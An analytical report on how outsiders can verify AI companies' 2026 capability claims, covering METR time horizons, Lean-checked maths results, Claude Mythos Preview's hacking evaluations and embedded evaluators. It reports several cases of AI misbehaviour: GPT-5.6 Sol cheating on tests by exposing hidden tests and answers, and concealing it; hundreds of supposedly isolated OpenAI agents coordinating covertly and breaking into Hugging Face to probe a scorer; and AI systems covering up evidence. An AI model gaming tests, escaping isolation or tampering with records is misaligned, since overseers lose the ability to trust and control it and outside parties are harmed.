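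The result changed the evaluators' minds about how efficiently AI systems can solve the games. Before the benchmark launched, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not accept it as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It had taken that position before the result was known, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real work.

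### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It estimates how long each task in a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, then has the model attempt them. It fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

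In June, METR (2026) published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on many tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
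|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart because a small change in the results for the longest tasks can greatly change where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at 75% of two-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 45% of the time, cheats 20% of the time and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the curve crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 65%, and the curve falls so gently that it reaches 50% only at about 234 hours, far beyond any task in the example. Excluding the attempts with cheating puts the crossing at about 30 hours.

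Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all honestly. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

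Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, the evaluator concluded that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models, and could not fully automate AI research. Someone who expected Sol to be about as good as its best competitors therefore has no strong reason to change their view, though they should allow for the possibility that it is much better. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

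The test was much more informative about Sol's behaviour. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, although it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. But the post reports that Sol concealed misbehaviour, a finding that a company using its approval to protect its image would have wanted to remove.

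### What it takes to re-run a score

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test that gave o3 its 25.2%, because the company never released that version of the model. Outsiders can re-run a test only if the model tested was a fixed version that they can still use.

The developer also has to state how much computing the model used. Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, so an evaluator needs to know the setting to repeat the test. A run costs $17,000 to $50,000, so a university department could afford to check ARC Prize's figures, but few departments could afford many runs.

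The tasks have to be new to the model. A holdout set protects against training on the answers, but it would not have stopped Sol from finding them during the test. Evaluators also need to keep the answers out of the model's reach and inspect how it got its results.

Finally, the evaluator or developer has to publish the harness. OpenAI could work out why Sol did badly because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and game records. Without them, OpenAI could have complained about the score but would have had trouble showing what was wrong.

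OpenAI disclosed less about some of its own launch figures. Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra launch page and found that five scores had changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version and harness, but that does not easily explain a drop of almost ten points. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic. Two Stanford researchers looked for the method behind the false-statement figure and found that OpenAI had not even given the number of questions.

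### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Lean is a programming language for writing out every step of a proof, and its software rejects any step that does not follow. A skeptical mathematician can download the file and run the check.

This makes a Lean proof unusually persuasive to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic thinks a theorem has a 10% chance of being true. They think a developer would produce an accepted Lean proof half the time if the theorem is true, and at most once in 10,000 attempts if it is false. The likelihood ratio is at least 5,000, so the proof raises their probability to at least 99.8%, even if they think the developer is dishonest.

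But the check covers only the exact statement in the file. A person still has to confirm that the file adds no assumptions, that it contains no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing step), and that the formal statement means what its author claims.

OpenAI's best-known theorem shows why the wording matters. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal OpenAI system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. The theorem, stated in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), is that a smooth force can accelerate a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem allows a solution of this kind. But according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), most people take the Navier–Stokes problem to be about a fluid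 with no outside force, which the theorem does not cover. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

Mathematicians believe that the proof is technically correct, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later, but they had learned little from the 166-page paper. They also cannot assume that the Lean file vouches for the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain the problem with a simple example. They gave Astra the true statement that

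$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

together with a false proof, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the expression is 1. They asked Astra to write this proof in Lean. It produced a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the theorem passed the check although the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. The paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim the paper is wrong, only that it needs the same review as any other. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to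 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

In August OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and conceded that results without Lean proofs might be wrong. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

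OpenAI withdrew three preprints because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction on which the two others depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about those without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

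Later that month, OpenAI announced a result on another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed on 10 November that the formal statement of the result, written in Lean, matched the first half of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the code, about a million lines, so that other people can check it themselves. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists did not claim to understand fully.

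The position was less clear for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with the company's Claude and announced on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis. Both articles could be right if the specialists had checked only that the code ran. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

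A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. GPT-5 had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, and the solutions in them could all have passed a Lean check.

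A proof also does not establish how capable the model is. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt, but it did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

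The amount of human help is also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation were true, the Lean proof would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

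## Claude Mythos Preview: a model most parties could not test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. The company also could not freely publish its evidence that the model can break into computers, because a working attack on software that nobody has fixed would help criminals. Mathematicians, by contrast, can check a published proof without using the model that wrote it.

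### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To use a flaw in an attack, the attacker must also build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Six weeks later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at building complete attacks had concerned them most.

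Anthropic said it was withholding the model so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had anything similar, and that it needed better safeguards before selling such models widely. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model, also for a small group.

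In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any. The researchers then had Mythos Preview look for new flaws, partly because it could not have memorised flaws that were still unknown.

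Outsiders could check very little of this. Software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They reported that human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic hired the experts and sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the thousands of flaws.

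Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of some of its unreleased findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document with the same code. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, after which anyone could confirm that the document had existed in April. A hash cannot show that a flaw is real, but a company that had invented its findings would be exposed by the deadline. The hashes did little to support the total because they covered only some of the flaws.

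Critics had complained about unverifiable claims from Anthropic before. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Security researchers objected that the company had published none of the technical traces that defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic held the logs, so someone who doubted the company had little reason to believe that figure. The evidence for Mythos Preview was better, because the makers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had received and fixed the flaws that Anthropic described, and a government institute had tested the model.

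### Ten attempts on a simulated network

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step network attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 later completed the same attack once in ten attempts. On separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

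AISI then received a newer version. The table combines AISI's April results with those in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The second network includes industrial control systems.

| Model | Complete attacks on the company network | Complete attacks on the industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
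| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three to six successes could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, their totals would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial network is better evidence that it was stronger, because no model had completed that attack before.

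Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were already using the stronger version in April, so AISI's first result understated the capabilities of the model they had. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt also held the scores down, since the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The model began with access to the network and, like Kimi K3 later, faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

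The test also did not cover much of Anthropic's claim. The simulated networks contain weaknesses that their designers put there, whereas Anthropic said the model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades. Willison (2026) took AISI's report as support for the claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities, but the results are more direct evidence of its ability to attack networks.

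### Was the model exceptional?

Anthropic could gain from alarm about Mythos, since calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used curl software, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The sceptics' most cited evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented this and another study as evidence that small models could reproduce most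 of the showcased analyses.

After a reader objected, Fort ran the repaired FreeBSD code through six of the models, three times each. Three of the models reported a flaw in every run. A warning from one of those three has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the model reports a flaw whether or not it is there. Only one model was right about both the broken and the repaired code in every run.

Fort argued that a good system for narrowing the search mattered more than the model. He did not claim that small models could find and exploit these flaws unaided. The essay on the Forum describes a test of the unaided case, in which researchers at Semgrep, another security company, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws. None of the models identified either flaw. AISLE later built a system that scanned code without being told where to look, and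 AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that this system found the FreeBSD flaw with a small model. According to the essay, AISLE made no such claim for the OpenBSD flaw.

Both sides had a commercial interest in their claims. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called Mythos marketing hype and cited AISLE's research as his main evidence. The essayist later learned that Schneier was an adviser to AISLE.

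Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on general sale and scored about as well on many hacking tests, yet no catastrophe had followed. Epoch AI found that the scores were similar because some tests had used the earlier version of Mythos Preview and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The essay reports that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built the most powerful kind of attack for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

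Whether Mythos Preview looks exceptional also depends on when the trend was drawn. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, but it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. It also could not tell how far above the trend the models were, because its tasks were too easy and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones every time.

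Parties agreed less about whether the model had become much better at *finding* flaws. Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in Firefox in April. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But the organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for much of the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms. This is weak evidence against the model, because curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and other AI tools had already searched it, so there may have been little left to find.

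To settle the matter, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget. Anthropic's comparison on 7,000 entry points comes close, but the models had equal numbers of runs rather than equal budgets, and outsiders cannot repeat it. On this evidence, Epoch seems right that the model was a large advance in building exploits but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

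### How parties without access reacted

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that people across the industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into the systems of financial institutions, among others. Banks and regulators without access could not test that claim. They could follow AISI's advice to install security updates promptly, control access to systems and keep detailed logs. These steps are sensible even if Mythos Preview is overrated, so taking them would reveal little about what a bank believed.

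*That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that governments wanted independent verification even while experts disagreed about the model. Britain was well placed to provide it, because AISI had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023 and could compare the model with earlier ones. An allied government without such an institute could read AISI's report but had no way to find out whether the model would break into the government's own systems.

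The White House became more willing to discuss AI with China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue talks with China on AI, but the team had not seemed very interested. He said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Before Trump's visit to China in May, officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. A senior official publicly confirmed that the White House wanted one. This was a real change of policy but a small commitment, since a channel does not oblige either government to slow AI development. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance.

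The evidence about Beijing's beliefs is second-hand. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", but the government may not share their view. The Los Angeles Times also described a pattern of Beijing claiming to be behind in earlier diplomacy and then winning concessions, so such despair could be useful to Beijing whether or not it was sincere. A change in behaviour would be better evidence. At the 2024 talks in Switzerland, Chinese officials had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. If Beijing was now willing to discuss an emergency channel, it had probably become more worried, though it could also have wanted a better relationship with Trump.

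### The suspension in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to trusted organisations. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that by then about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access through Glasswing.

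Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not specify the security concern. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

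Amazon had apparently prompted the order by telling officials that it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the method was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards in general, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). SecurityBrief US reports that Anthropic also argued that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

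AISLE had made much the same argument against Anthropic in April. The two companies were discussing different flaws, so Anthropic did not contradict itself. But its interests had changed since April, when it benefited if people thought its model could do what others could not. In June it benefited if officials thought what Amazon had found was ordinary.

The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the whole order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had taken steps with the government to address the risks, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's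 powerful AI models*.

Officials said very little about what they believed, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders had to infer officials' beliefs from the order itself, which had at least two plausible causes. Officials may have feared that foreign attackers would get the model's full hacking ability. Or they may have wanted to punish Anthropic and issued the order without much fear of the model. They were in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and they had already put it on a national security blacklist.

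Some evidence suggests that the fear was real. The order reportedly ended the National Security Agency's own access to Mythos, a large loss to accept for a gesture. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, which was not a party to the dispute, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government restored Mythos 5 to trusted American users before it restored the safer Fable 5 to the public, which suggests that officials worried mostly about who could use the ability.

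For a foreign government, the order was better evidence of what American officials believed than of how capable the model was. If those officials had relied on what Anthropic and Amazon told them, their alarm added no new measurement. An analyst in Beijing who treated Anthropic's announcement, the White House's alarm and the suspension as three separate pieces of evidence could have been counting the announcement three times. The order made no exception for allies, so they also learned that they could lose access. Anthropic had extended Glasswing to Indian companies only days before.

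### How much withholding should count

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, which a company with an ordinary model would normally avoid, so the decision looks like a costly signal. But Anthropic gave up less than it would have by selling to no one, since partners who used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fort described this as several times the price of Opus 4.6, so fewer ordinary customers might have bought the model anyway. The general public had to wait nine weeks for Fable 5. Anthropic also gained a reputation for having the most formidable model in the world, which may have been worth more than the lost sales.

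Withholding is direct evidence only of what the company believed about its model, and the company could be wrong. Suppose Anthropic would judge its model dangerous 90% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it were not. If it withheld a model 80% of the time when it thought the model dangerous and never otherwise, withholding would have a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 4.5$$

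An observer who began at 30% should then move to 66%. Now suppose that it would also withhold a model it thought safe 30% of the time, for the publicity. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 1.9$$

and the same observer should move only to 45%. These probabilities are invented, but the observer's estimate of the publicity motive clearly matters a great deal. If other developers find that a restricted launch attracts attention, the motive will grow and each new one will be weaker evidence. OpenAI's similar plans in April could mean that a competitor had independently seen the same danger, or that it had seen the same opportunity.

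AISI's test did not depend on Anthropic's motives in this way. Anthropic could choose whether to give AISI access and which version to send, but it could not make a weak model complete the attack. Someone who doubted the model's ability to attack poorly defended networks, at least, should therefore have been persuaded more by its completing the attack in three of ten attempts than by Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

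Access widened over the summer and autumn. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in the company's security product. In October, security professionals could apply to a new Anthropic programme with three levels of access. By then outsiders could also run Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that had nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

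## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can learn very little about how fast a developer is building its next model by using the one it has released. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Only people with access to the companies' internal records could check either claim.

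### What the companies claimed about their own research

Anthropic's 26% is the share of research work that Claude led under human supervision. The company used its own models to rate the work, so a sceptic would need to see both the work and the ratings to check the figure. The share also does not measure how much faster research went. If it refers to working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast.

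OpenAI defined its intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. Anthropic had written in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

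In its August risk report, Anthropic made the more reassuring claim that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. The company's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, so it matters whether the true speedup is 1.3x or 1.97x.

Other governments care because the pace of research determines how long a lead lasts. Suppose a Chinese developer trails an American one by four months. If both keep the same pace, the gap is still four months a year later. If only the American developer doubles its pace, the gap after a year is 16 months of progress at the old pace. Rival developers also want to know what is causing the speed-up so that they can copy it.

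### Who gets in, and on what terms

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost the same access as an employee. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work and Anthropic pays for it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

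The two companies already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. This seems right, because an assessor that upset Anthropic could lose sales as well as the assessment contract, and readers cannot tell how much this risk affects its conclusions.

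In October Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to what its own risk assessment team has. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal material and details of model architecture. METR will publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. Evaluators are also supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and taking no funding from it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Accenture's contract.

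METR worked with Anthropic in three different ways that autumn, and the company's control over the text was different each time.

| Evaluator and task | Access | Who pays the evaluator | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | The model | Nobody; the agreement was unpaid | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
| METR, study of the pace of research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free tokens | Could remove any non-public information |
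| METR, six embedded staff | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | METR's donors | Can request redactions in set categories |
| Accenture, embedded | Close to an employee's | Anthropic | Standards for reporting not settled |

METR can afford to refuse money from AI companies. Its *Updates* lists around $71 million in commitments raised in six months. But its independence is still limited. It depends on the companies for access, and NPR reports that it shares a research centre with some of their staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. The field is so small that it is hard to find evaluators with the right skills and no such ties.

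Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people could not audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If six people can read a fifth of the relevant records, and three serious problems are scattered at random through all the records, the chance of missing all three is $0.8^3$, or 51%. A clean report from them would be weak evidence, as were the first aerial searches for Soviet missiles. They can improve their chances by looking first where problems are most likely, which is easier if they can talk to the staff.

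On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because all six companies signed, signing does not help anyone distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation of large developers but does not require it.

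OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, attacked the system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Findings like these are convincing even if the company dislikes them, because its engineers can repeat the attack.

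### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before either company promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI had let outsiders examine an incident. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of hacking ability. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published their own findings.

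Hugging Face could see what the intruding agents had done to its systems but not why, whereas METR could examine the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to work out how the test's scorer operated, rather than to steal the answers. This was more specific than press accounts, which usually described the agents as trying to cheat on a benchmark.

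Outsiders' access therefore changed the account from one of a faulty test that leaked onto the internet to one of large-scale coordination that OpenAI had not noticed in time. OpenAI had an interest in a narrower account, so METR's examination of the evidence gave readers more reason to believe the reported number of agents. The most reassuring figure came from OpenAI itself, which found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup used for ChatGPT.

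This kind of investigation depends on records that the company keeps and that its agents may be able to alter. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as they protect other critical security systems.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

The most detailed outside check on automated research came on 5 November. It was part of an arrangement that METR and Anthropic had begun earlier in the year, separate from the embedded evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

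METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though different analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

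When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities. If its true rate of progress before October 2025 was 36% higher than measured, that correction alone would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

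Data on unreleased models made it easier to judge whether AI progress had accelerated. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded from public evidence that it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a jump, but it was one data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it. METR had records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It also had scores for three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady rate.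 That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

METR thought that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped people work faster and did little of the research on its own. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is compatible with a doubled overall pace, because the work would take about half as long if people did 55% of it 12 times as fast and the rest no faster.

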